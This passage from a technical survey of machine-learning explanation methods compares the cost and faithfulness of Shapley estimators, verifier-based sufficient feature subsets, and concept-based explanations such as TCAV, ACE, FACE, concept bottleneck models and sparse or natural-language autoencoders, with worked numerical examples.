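| Method | Training time (minutes) | Time to explain 1,000 images (minutes) | Removal score (lower is better) | Inclusion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 146.49 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | – | 1,089.50 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP with a surrogate model | 73.22 | 586.12 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GradCAM | – | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
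| Integrated gradients | – | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

GradCAM makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer of the network. The surrogate is an additional model that imitates the original when parts of the picture are missing. The last two columns measure how well a separate test model agrees on average with the original prediction as the experimenters remove the highest-scored squares or show only those.

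FastSHAP explains 1,000 images in 2.4 seconds, but only after almost two and a half hours of training. Including training, it takes less total time than KernelSHAP after about 135 images, and less than integrated gradients after about 166,000.

 Compared with KernelSHAP, the training pays for itself after about 135 images. Compared with integrated gradients, it takes about 166,000.

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on tables of data with 12 to 96 features, where they could check the results against accurate Shapley values. On three datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match FastSHAP, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. But sampling keeps improving the longer it runs, while a user of FastSHAP can't get a more accurate answer by waiting. For photographs, Jethani and colleagues also left out the correction that makes the scores add up. FastSHAP normally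 learns from the surrogate, so its scores describe the original model only as well as the surrogate imitates it.

Training an explainer takes less computation if it learns from rough estimates based on a few samples, because the errors average out over many inputs. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) found that FastSHAP was slightly more accurate than this approach at the largest computing budget, and that both were much more accurate than running KernelSHAP separately on each input.

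Training a selector together with the network that evaluates its selections carries a more serious risk. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. Suppose it marks a pixel in the top left corner of every dog picture and one in the bottom right corner of every cat picture. The second network can learn to recover the answer from the pixel's position. Its predictions are then perfect, but the explanation contains nothing about dogs or cats. Training the second network to make the best possible prediction from any subset of the features prevents this, because a corner pixel then doesn't help it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) reaches the related conclusion that L2X selects the most informative features, as claimed, only if the second network makes such predictions.

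The savings are especially attractive for large language models, where each pass is expensive and the features are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads. Occluding a 1,000-token text one token at a time takes 1,000 passes. *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes an amortised explainer by Yang and colleagues that needs only the list of numbers, called an embedding, by which the language model represents each token. The score of token i is

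Wᵀeᵢ + b

where eᵢ is its embedding and training sets W and b. After one pass to obtain the embeddings, each score takes a single weighted sum. The formula is the same for every token, so a word such as "not" can change the score of its neighbour only if the neighbour's embedding already reflects it.

### Dropping one feature at a time

For a neural network, the simple search that drops one feature at a time needs a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network. After each removal, the verifier checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the prediction. If they don't, the search puts the feature back.

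These are the steps for f = (a and b) or c at (1, 1, 1), in two orders that lead to different subsets:

| Order | First question | Second question | Third question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Is {b, c} sufficient? Yes | Is {c} sufficient? Yes | Is the empty set sufficient? No | {c} |
| c, a, b | Is {a, b} sufficient? Yes | Is {b} sufficient? No | Is {a} sufficient? No | {a, b} |

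The search takes one question per feature, so a picture of 784 pixels takes 784 questions. Each question covers infinitely many inputs, so testing samples can't settle it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a verifier can, using a small network with three input features. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives 15 points to class 1 and 46 to class 2, so it predicts class 2. To check whether the second and third features are sufficient, the verifier lets the first take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates the range of each unit. One unit adds twice the first feature, twice the second and once the third, so its range is 3 to 5. The verifier carries these ranges through to the output and gets 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The output ranges don't overlap, so the second and third features guarantee the prediction.

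In larger networks, simple ranges soon become too wide to prove anything, and the verifier must examine many separate cases to get an exact answer. Answering one such question is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Finding the smallest sufficient subset is harder still. According to Bassan, Huang and Katz, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that the problem is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. For neural networks, it belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed subset is difficult. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) extended these results from yes-or-no inputs to continuous ones in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*.

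They also proved that even guaranteeing a subset within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest, where n is the number of features, is intractable in general. For 784 pixels, √n is 28, so if the smallest sufficient subset had ten pixels, this guarantee would allow up to about 280. These results concern the worst case, and a method without guarantees may still find small subsets quickly in practice.

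### Verifying a smaller network

One way to reduce the computation is to run the verifier on a smaller network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge units that behave alike and widen the smaller network's output ranges so that they always contain the original network's outputs. Any subset that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore also sufficient for the original. If a subset isn't sufficient for the smaller network, it may still be sufficient for the original, so the program splits some of the merged units and checks again.

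In their small example, with the second and third features fixed, merging three units into one widens the ranges to 12–28 and 31–59. These still don't overlap, so they prove that the two features are enough. With only the third feature fixed, the ranges are 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap and so don't show whether that feature is enough by itself. Merging only two of the units narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55, which proves that it is.

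They measured the average time per picture for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB):

| Pictures | Search on the full network | Search with merged units | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 seconds | 122 seconds | 0.56 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds | 1.17 seconds |
| GTSRB | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds | 0.14 seconds |

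For traffic signs, merging cut the time from six and a half hours to just under three. Anchors, which relies on sampling, was thousands of times faster on the photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), but only 3 per cent of its subsets for CIFAR-10 and 17 per cent for GTSRB were sufficient. The proofs cover only changes within a set distance of the original picture, and the explanations are long. With the search limited to 100 seconds, the subsets for handwritten digits averaged 204 of the 784 pixels with merging and 409 without.

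### Models that make the search easier

Another option is to choose a model that is easier to explain, such as a neural additive model, which processes each feature separately. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues use this structure to find the smallest sufficient subset of features, not just a minimal one. They first sort the features by how far each could push the total towards the opposite decision. The smallest subset keeps the features with the largest effects, so they only need to find how many to keep. A binary search does this quickly by halving the number of possibilities at each step.

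The loan model has the same additive structure. Suppose we want to know which facts guarantee the refusal if income may change by up to 5 thousand, years in the job by one, age by two and missed payments by one. These changes could raise s by at most 0.25, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.8 respectively. The applicant is 0.5 below the threshold. Changing the first three facts could raise s by at most 0.39 in total, which is not enough for approval, so the missed payment alone is sufficient to guarantee the refusal. With no limits on the changes, all four facts were needed.

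On a breast cancer dataset, this method took 36 seconds and found subsets averaging 4.0 features, while the ordinary search took 635 seconds and returned subsets averaging 16.6. On one set of credit data, the new method was slower than the ordinary search (318 seconds against 146), but its subsets averaged 5.6 features instead of 15.6. Replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time on the credit data to about 7 seconds, but only a quarter of the subsets were sufficient.

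### Exceptions make the search harder

Allowing a few exceptions can make the search harder, because fixing another feature may lower the probability that the prediction stays the same. Suppose a model clears a parcel if the sender and recipient are both in Norway or both outside it, and each is equally likely to be in any of ten countries. For a parcel sent within Norway, fixing both countries guarantees clearance. Fixing only the sender leaves a 10 per cent chance, since the recipient must also be in Norway. Fixing neither gives an 82 per cent chance. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the search can't drop either country by itself, so it returns both, even though fixing neither would meet the threshold.

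Bassan, Huang and Katz show that this problem does not arise for global reasons, which are based on the average probability over all inputs. In the parcel example, the average is 70 per cent with neither country fixed, 82 per cent with one and 100 per cent with both. Fixing another feature never lowers this average, so dropping features one at a time leads to a minimal subset. The search takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly, if we calculate the probabilities from a fixed set of real cases. For a single prediction by a neural network, the same task is NP-hard.

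A global reason, however, shows a bank which features generally settle the model's decisions, so every applicant would receive the same list. It may suit an auditor, but it doesn't show a refused applicant which of her own circumstances were enough for the refusal.

### Networks that select their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a network to output a sufficient subset of features along with its prediction. The network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network runs a second time with those features kept and the others changed. Training penalises wrong predictions, predictions that change in the second run, and large subsets.

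The experimenters compared it on ImageNet photographs with methods that explain an ordinary network afterwards. SIS and gradient search are two earlier ways of looking for sufficient subsets. The experimenters tested each subset by searching for small changes to the other pixels that would alter the prediction.

| Method | Share of pixels in the subset | Time per explanation | Share of subsets that passed the test |
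|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | 0.46% | about 0.0001 seconds | 80.9% |
| SIS | 0.15% | 262 seconds | 77.3% |
| Anchors | 20.3% | 119 seconds | 88.9% |
| Gradient search | 79.0% | 267 seconds | 90.9% |

Producing an explanation takes almost no computation once the network is trained, but training takes at least twice as much computation as usual. The network's accuracy on ImageNet also fell by 4.7 per cent. On film reviews, accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent, and 98 per cent of the chosen subsets of words kept the prediction when a neutral marker replaced the rest of the text. These subsets contained 29 per cent of the text. Those chosen by Anchors contained about 1 per cent, but passed the same test 40 per cent of the time.

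Passing a search for harmful changes doesn't prove that a subset is sufficient. On CIFAR-10, 86 per cent of the Anchors subsets passed the search, while the verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* confirmed only 3 per cent. The two experiments used different networks and settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about the 80.9 per cent. The self-explaining network also both selects the features and tests whether they are enough, so in principle it could develop the kind of code that selectors and predictors can. Because it is a new model, it can't explain the decisions of a model that a bank already uses.

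### Whether cost is a property of the explanation

One could object that the amount of computation is a property of the method, not of the explanation. For the loan, four multiplications give the same Shapley values as working through all 16 subsets, and nobody could tell from the values which method produced them.

The objection is right about individual sets of scores, but the hardness results apply to every possible method. Unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong, no program can quickly find the smallest sufficient subset for every neural network. Anyone who requires this type of explanation must either accept that it may take a long time to compute or restrict the choice of model.

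A better reason to hesitate is that rewarding speed can favour unfaithful explanations. The fastest method would return the same heatmap for every picture without running the network. Replacing proofs with samples made the search on credit data about 46 times faster but left three quarters of the subsets insufficient. Slow methods aren't necessarily more faithful, though. On handwritten digits, SIS took 323 seconds per picture, more than twice as long as the search with merged units, and at most a quarter of its subsets were sufficient.

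It makes more sense to set a limit on computing time than to give an explanation extra points for speed. The limit depends on the use. A clerk with a customer waiting may have two seconds, while an auditor can leave a verifier running overnight.

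## Input features or human concepts as the units of explanation

An explanation can be correct, sufficient and quick to compute and still be in units that its reader doesn't recognise. The loan example avoids this problem because the model's inputs, such as income, age and missed payments, are also things people talk about. With a photograph, the network receives 50,176 pixels, while a person sees a dog, its ears and the grass behind it. We can explain the network's answer by scoring either its input features or concepts, which are units of meaning that people name and recognise, such as "striped" or "wing colour".

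Input features have strong advantages. Every model has them, so nobody has to label anything before computing the scores. Together they make up the whole input, so the list can't omit anything the model received. They are also definite, since two people won't disagree about a pixel's brightness as they might about whether a texture is striped.

The argument for concepts is that a highlighted pixel shows where the network responds but not what it responds to. A bright patch on a fire engine could mean the colour red, the ladder or the shape of the cab. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of heatmaps for two cats, where one cat's ears are brighter than the other's. A reader can't tell from these how much ears matter when the network recognises cats. Some concepts are also properties of the whole picture and not of any group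 of pixels. For example, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses whether a network that recognises doctors is influenced by the person being a woman.

### File size and sound waves

Samek and colleagues used heatmap file size as a rough measure of readability, and the methods ranked in the same order on both of their networks. On ResNet-50, the files averaged 694 bytes for occlusion, 2,928 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 5,978 for integrated gradients.

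File size favours a blank heatmap and also depends on the settings. Occlusion's files are small largely because the grey square covered only 169 positions, so the heatmap contains 169 measurements. JPEG compression also stores smooth areas in very few bytes, so blurring any heatmap would improve its result. File size also can't show whether a highlighted patch is something people have a name for.

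Samek and colleagues trained a network to distinguish male from female speakers in recordings of spoken digits. Its input was the raw waveform, a list of 8,000 measurements of the sound wave, and it was right 91.7 per cent of the time. Relevance propagation gave each measurement a score. The scores showed that the network relied mainly on the outer edge of the wave, but it was hard to learn more from them because a single point on a sound wave means nothing to a listener.

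They then converted the recordings into spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is at each moment, and trained another network on those. The high scores were now on the lowest fundamental frequencies, which determine a voice's pitch, for male speakers, and on the harmonics just above for female speakers. This agrees with earlier research on speech. Each spectrogram has 227 × 227 = 51,529 values, over six times as many as the waveform, but its heatmap was much easier to read because every position stands for a time and a frequency.

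Accuracy rose to 95.9 per cent. The rise may be due to chance, since the first network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across test groups, but there was no sign that readable inputs made the predictions worse. More importantly, the second heatmap explains a different network, so it doesn't show what the waveform network was doing. For a model that nobody can retrain, Samek and colleagues suggest changing the units afterwards, for example by adding up the scores within meaningful phases of the recording, as specialists do with heartbeat traces.

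### A separate vocabulary for the explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues also leave the model's inputs unchanged and use separate units for the explanation, which they call an interpretable representation. For photographs, these units are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels that a standard algorithm outlines. If x is the photograph as the model receives it, x′ is a list with a 1 for every superpixel present.

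Suppose the algorithm divides a photograph into six patches, called superpixels, so x′ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). One of LIME's random variations might be z′ = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1), which represents the photograph with the second and fifth patches greyed out. The explanation has one weight for each patch, although the network receives only pixels. For text, x′ records which words are present.

A superpixel is a compromise between a pixel and a concept. An algorithm forms it only by grouping similar neighbouring pixels. The resulting region may cover a dog's ear, but it isn't labelled as an ear or linked to ears in other photographs.

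The choice of vocabulary also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The brown tint covers every patch, so no list of present or absent patches can explain the label. A list of words has a similar limitation because it ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same x′.

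### Asking about a concept with examples

Kim and colleagues developed testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, so that users could ask a trained network about any concept they liked. The user defines the concept by collecting examples of it. The method then has six steps:

1. Collect pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity of every unit in a chosen layer.
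3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples and scaled to length 1.
4. For each picture x of the class in question, such as zebras, calculate the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a) · v. Here a is the layer's activity for x, and h computes the network's "zebra" output from that activity. S(x) measures how steeply the output rises when the activity moves slightly in the concept's direction.
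5. Calculate the TCAV score, the fraction of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive.
6. Repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

Suppose that the layer has only two units. Striped pictures produce an average activity of (5, 4) and random pictures an average of (1, 1), and the classifier's boundary is at right angles to the line between these two points. The line goes 4 across and 3 up, so its length is 5 and v = (0.8, 0.6). For four pictures of zebras, the calculation might look like this:

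| Zebra picture | Gradient of the output | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| C | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| D | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 |

S(x) is positive for three of the four pictures, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score counts only the signs of S(x), so C affects it as much as B does, and 0.75 doesn't mean that stripes account for 75 per cent of the output. The score also describes the class as a whole. Explaining the prediction for picture D requires D's own S(x), which shows that a little more "stripedness" would slightly lower the output.

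The significance test is necessary because a classifier will find some direction even if the "concept" is a random set of pictures. In one layer, for example, "dotted" seemed important for zebras until the test eliminated it. But the test only detects whether an effect is consistent, so a concept with a tiny effect can still pass. If 500 runs have an average score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is 0.10/√500 = 0.0045. The average is then more than four standard errors away from 0.5, and the concept passes easily.

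Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used image networks. They confirmed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, although nobody had trained the network to recognise a person's sex. Using only 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine, they showed that the network responded to arms when identifying dumbbells.

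They also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. At level 1, a type of aneurysm typical of more serious disease had a relatively high score, and the network often mistook level 1 for level 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less importance at level 1. With a heatmap, she would have had to identify the aneurysms herself in each photograph.

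In a controlled experiment, Kim et al. trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. The word was always correct in one training set and wrong at various rates in the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without words to estimate whether each relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these estimates.

They then showed heatmaps from two of these networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The workers' ratings identified the more important one only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. People were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is good evidence that heatmaps can fail to help people answer even a simple question about concepts. It doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because no participants received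 TCAV scores.

The choice of units is partly independent of the choice of method. Samek and colleagues point out that occlusion could suppress the group of neurons that represents a concept instead of covering part of the picture. Relevance propagation could stop at the layer containing those neurons and add up their scores.

### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV can answer only the questions that someone thinks of asking. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, object that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may choose the wrong ones. They consider a precise definition of "concept" difficult, so they set three demands instead:

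- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings.
- Coherency: examples of the concept look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the concept has to be present for the model to predict the class correctly.

A single pixel fails the demand for meaningfulness, whereas a patch of zebra skin can meet it.

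Their method, ACE, starts with about 50 pictures of a class. It cuts up each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts and textures, which gives about 7,250 pieces in all. ACE enlarges each piece to the network's normal input size, runs it through the network and groups pieces that produce similar activity in a late layer. It discards pieces that don't fit any group well, such as a patch of grass that appears in only one picture of a police van. Finally, it computes a TCAV score for each remaining group, using the group's pieces as examples of the concept.

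In tests, 30 people had to find the odd one out among six image pieces. They succeeded 99 per cent of the time with ACE's groups and 97 per cent of the time with concepts that people had labelled by hand. They found it harder to agree on names for the groups. When they described a group in one word, on average 56 per cent chose the most common word or a synonym.

Surprisingly, the most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training pictures and found jerseys in 48. They also pasted pieces of each class's four most important concepts at random on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still named the right class more than 80 per cent of the time. Scattered pieces of zebra skin were enough for the network to answer "zebra", with no animal in the picture. Concepts can therefore pass the same kind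 of sufficiency test as input features.

### Concepts that preserve the prediction

ACE groups pieces by the activity they produce in the network, and later methods break that activity down into components. Neither approach guarantees that the resulting concepts determine the network's answer. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by including the network's prediction in the search for concepts.

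They divide the network into an encoder, which turns pictures into activity, and a head, h, which turns the activity into class probabilities. Let A be a table of the encoder's activity with one row for each picture. A common technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates A by the product UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, and U contains the amount of each concept in each picture. No entry in either table can be negative, so concepts can only add to the activity and never cancel out. FACE chooses U and W to minimise

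½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ × KL( h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ) )

The first term is the squared error in the reconstructed activity. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities from the reconstruction differ from the original ones, and λ sets the weight of this term.

A small example shows why the second term is needed. Suppose that a picture produces the activity (10, 1) and that the head calculates 5 × (second unit) − 4. The result is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that the picture shows a rabbit. We have two candidate reconstructions:

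| Reconstruction | ½ × squared error | Probability of "rabbit" | KL divergence | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| (9, 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.50 |

Ordinary factorisation selects (10, 0.6) because it is closer to the original activity, although this pair reverses the prediction. FACE selects (9, 1), whose error is larger but is in a unit that does not affect the head's output.

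The same problem occurs in real networks. With CRAFT, a factorisation method from 2023, the reconstructed activity led to the right answer for only 40 per cent of a set of train pictures that the network had originally classified correctly. FACE kept all of them correct. Bhusal and colleagues also removed the concepts in order of importance and measured how much accuracy fell, on a scale where higher is better. For one network, the results were:

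| Pictures | ICE (an earlier method) | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| COCO | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

FACE has an advantage on this test because it fits its concepts to the head whose accuracy the test measures. That is reasonable if the goal is faithfulness, but the test doesn't measure readability. For faces with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair and FACE highlighted facial features. The FACE result may describe the network better, but it is harder to put into words. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people understand the concepts, and they acknowledge that the new term could affect how well they do. FACE also finds concepts for a whole class, not for one prediction, and so far works only for convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images.

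### Models that predict concepts first

All these methods look for concepts in a network that nobody trained to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead build the concepts into the model. Its prediction is

ŷ = f(ĉ), where ĉ = g(x)

The function g takes an input x, such as a knee x-ray, and predicts a list of named concepts, ĉ, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Then f calculates the answer from that list alone. A developer can convert an ordinary network to this design by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match the labels for its concept.

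A user can correct a concept and see what happens to the answer. Suppose that f calculates the severity of arthritis as

0.1 + 0.6 × bone spurs + 0.5 × joint narrowing

and that g reads an x-ray as bone spurs 2 and narrowing 1. The model predicts 1.8. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the 2 to 0. The prediction falls to 0.6, and the model doesn't need to read the x-ray again. In an ordinary network, even if we find a direction that corresponds to bone spurs, it is unclear how to change that concept without affecting others.

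The correction changes only the model's description of the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which often accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the value for swelling can improve the prediction, although reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

They tested the design on 36,369 knee x-ray records with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the best versions had an average error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best version misidentified 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. Using readable units therefore reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays.

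Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from labels already in the dataset, so the experiment measured the benefit of accurate corrections but didn't test how well radiologists would make them while using the model. Training f on the true concept values gives the lowest error when a user corrects every concept, but slightly higher error than other training methods when nobody corrects any.

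The main disadvantage is that someone must choose the concepts and label them in the training examples. If the list omits something important, f can't use it. A developer can add a direct connection from the input to the answer, but information about bone spurs may then bypass the bone-spur unit, so correcting that unit would change only part of the bone-spur information that affects the answer. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes later work that adds concepts to models after training, or has language models propose them. These methods reduce the labelling work, but a unit called "bone spur" can still respond to something else, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports evidence of such mismatches.

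### Words, dictionary features and sentences

A fixed list of concepts works for narrow tasks such as grading knee X-rays or identifying bird species. But a language model may have to handle law, chemistry and football in a single conversation, so nobody can list all its concepts in advance.

The simplest units for explaining a language model's output are the words in its input. As input features, they are clearly defined and need no labelling, and unlike pixels, they are readable. But a high importance score for "bank" doesn't show whether the model treated the word as a lender or the side of a river. In a sarcastic review, the sarcasm may not come from any particular word.

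Researchers therefore also look for units in the model's internal activity. Individual neurons are an obvious choice, but many respond to several unrelated things. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes, the superposition hypothesis attributes this to the model representing more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and approximates the activity as

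a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training penalises both errors in the approximation and the use of many directions at once. Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. If the penalty is the sum of these multipliers, using the third direction alone is better, because its penalty is 5 rather than 7. Each direction is a dictionary feature, so this layer represents three features with two units.

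Dictionary features don't require anyone to guess the concepts beforehand, and experimenters can change a feature to test its effect on the output. But the features have no names, so researchers have to interpret them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes how they do this by examining the texts in which a feature is active and the accompanying behaviour. The paper's own method instead starts with a concept written in words and derives a direction from the model's activity after it processes them. As with TCAV, the user knows what the concept is supposed to mean but has to think of it first.

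It is also doubtful that a dictionary divides the activity in the one right way. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that some features hide several meanings and some duplicate each other. It cites a 2025 paper by Patrick Leask and colleagues whose title states that sparse autoencoders "do not find canonical units of analysis". If two dictionaries can give different accounts of the same activity, their features are less definite units than words. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges the belief that neurons are unsuitable units, and notes that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse dictionaries in practice.

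Natural language autoencoders, pairs of models that turn a network's activity into text and back, use whole sentences as units. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that people can read the result directly, without studying examples of when a feature is active, and that the text can mention concepts the researcher didn't expect. A sentence can also express relations that a list of features leaves out, such as who did what to whom.

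The disadvantage is that fluent sentences can be false. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions include verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training doesn't make such claims less frequent. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) finds that with the usual training, the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour, but they also become less well written and include more unsupported details.

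Chen attributes part of the problem to rewarding a description only for how well it lets the second model predict a single activity. In a simplified case with one unit, one description makes activities of 4 and 6 equally likely. Another gives 5 a probability of 3/4, and 3 and 7 a probability of 1/8 each. The best single prediction is 5 for both, with an average squared error of 1, so the usual reward is the same for both descriptions. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activities that fit a description. On three families of language models, it kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported details and bad writing.

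In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the descriptions on auditing tasks, such as detecting whether a hint misled the model or whether the model made something up without saying so. They reduced the number of false claims and improved results by using activity from several layers and positions in the text. Performance on every task rose early in training, but on some it later fell. A developer therefore can't assume that the most heavily trained version is the best one for an audit.

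## Whether concept explanations mean what they appear to say

A pixel score makes a narrow claim about one pixel's effect on one output. A concept explanation claims more. Suppose a model grades a knee x-ray as severe arthritis and gives bone spurs as the main reason. A doctor who takes this at face value accepts four assumptions:

- The network represents bone spurs, so something inside it changes when spurs are present.
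- The label fits. The unit called "bone spurs" responds to spurs, and its value carries no other information.
- The listed concepts are enough to determine the grade.
- The doctor means the same by "bone spurs" as the people who labelled the training data, and can follow the whole explanation.

Any of these can be false without making the explanation look less convincing.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

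If a network recognises bedrooms by first recognising beds, beds should be easier to learn than bedrooms. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this by training a simple classifier for each concept on the internal activity of a standard image network. They measured normalised average precision, which is high if a classifier gives its top scores to pictures that contain the concept, and which adjusts for some concepts being rarer than others.

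| Pictures | Median for the concepts | Median for the classes they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% |

One method explained the scene class "bathroom" by the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five concepts were harder to learn than the class itself. Bathroom scored 43.3 per cent, while toilet scored 39.9 and screen door only 9.6. In each of the ten scene classes examined, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the class.

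Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. But a network can combine many weak signals into a strong one. If nine independent detectors are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. A bathroom could therefore be easier to recognise than any of its fixtures, even for a network that relies on fixtures. The explanation "because there is a countertop" would still mislead, because such a network can't reliably detect countertops.

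### Labels that depend on the examples

To connect concepts with a network's activity, researchers need a probe dataset, which is a set of pictures with the concepts labelled. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene-recognition network using two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures). The main concepts for an ice-hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

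Some difference was inevitable because an explanation can use only the concepts in its dataset. But 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels from the two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. One neuron was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. In most of these cases, the other dataset's label scored too low to count as a match, which suggests that the neuron wasn't simply responding to both concepts.

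They also used each dataset to compute TCAV's concept directions for 32 concepts. The similarity between the two directions for the same concept averaged less than 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet each direction was reasonably good at picking out its concept within its own dataset.

Suppose, for example, that chairs raise the activity of two units equally. In one dataset, the second unit also varies a lot for unrelated reasons, so the classifier relies on the first and the chair direction is (1, 0). In another dataset, the first unit has this unrelated variation, and the direction is (0, 1). Either direction can be used to detect chairs. But for a picture whose gradient is (1, −1), S(x) is 1 with the first direction, which implies that chairs raise the output, and −1 with the second, which implies that they lower it.

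Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but they admit that one is hard to find because few large datasets have concept labels.

Even a concept bottleneck model, which learns its concepts from labels during training, may attach a name to the wrong thing. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used heatmaps to find which pixels influenced each concept in a bird model. "Leg colour" did not depend mainly on the leg, and "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often had similar heatmaps, as brown upper parts, a striped breast and a short bill did in one model. Someone who saw only the heatmap for the breast might wrongly conclude that the model had examined the breast in particular.

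This is probably because the bird data gives every photograph of a species the same attribute labels. A network can therefore predict leg colour by recognising the species from any part of the bird, even if the legs are out of sight. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* acknowledges that the heatmaps may also be at fault.

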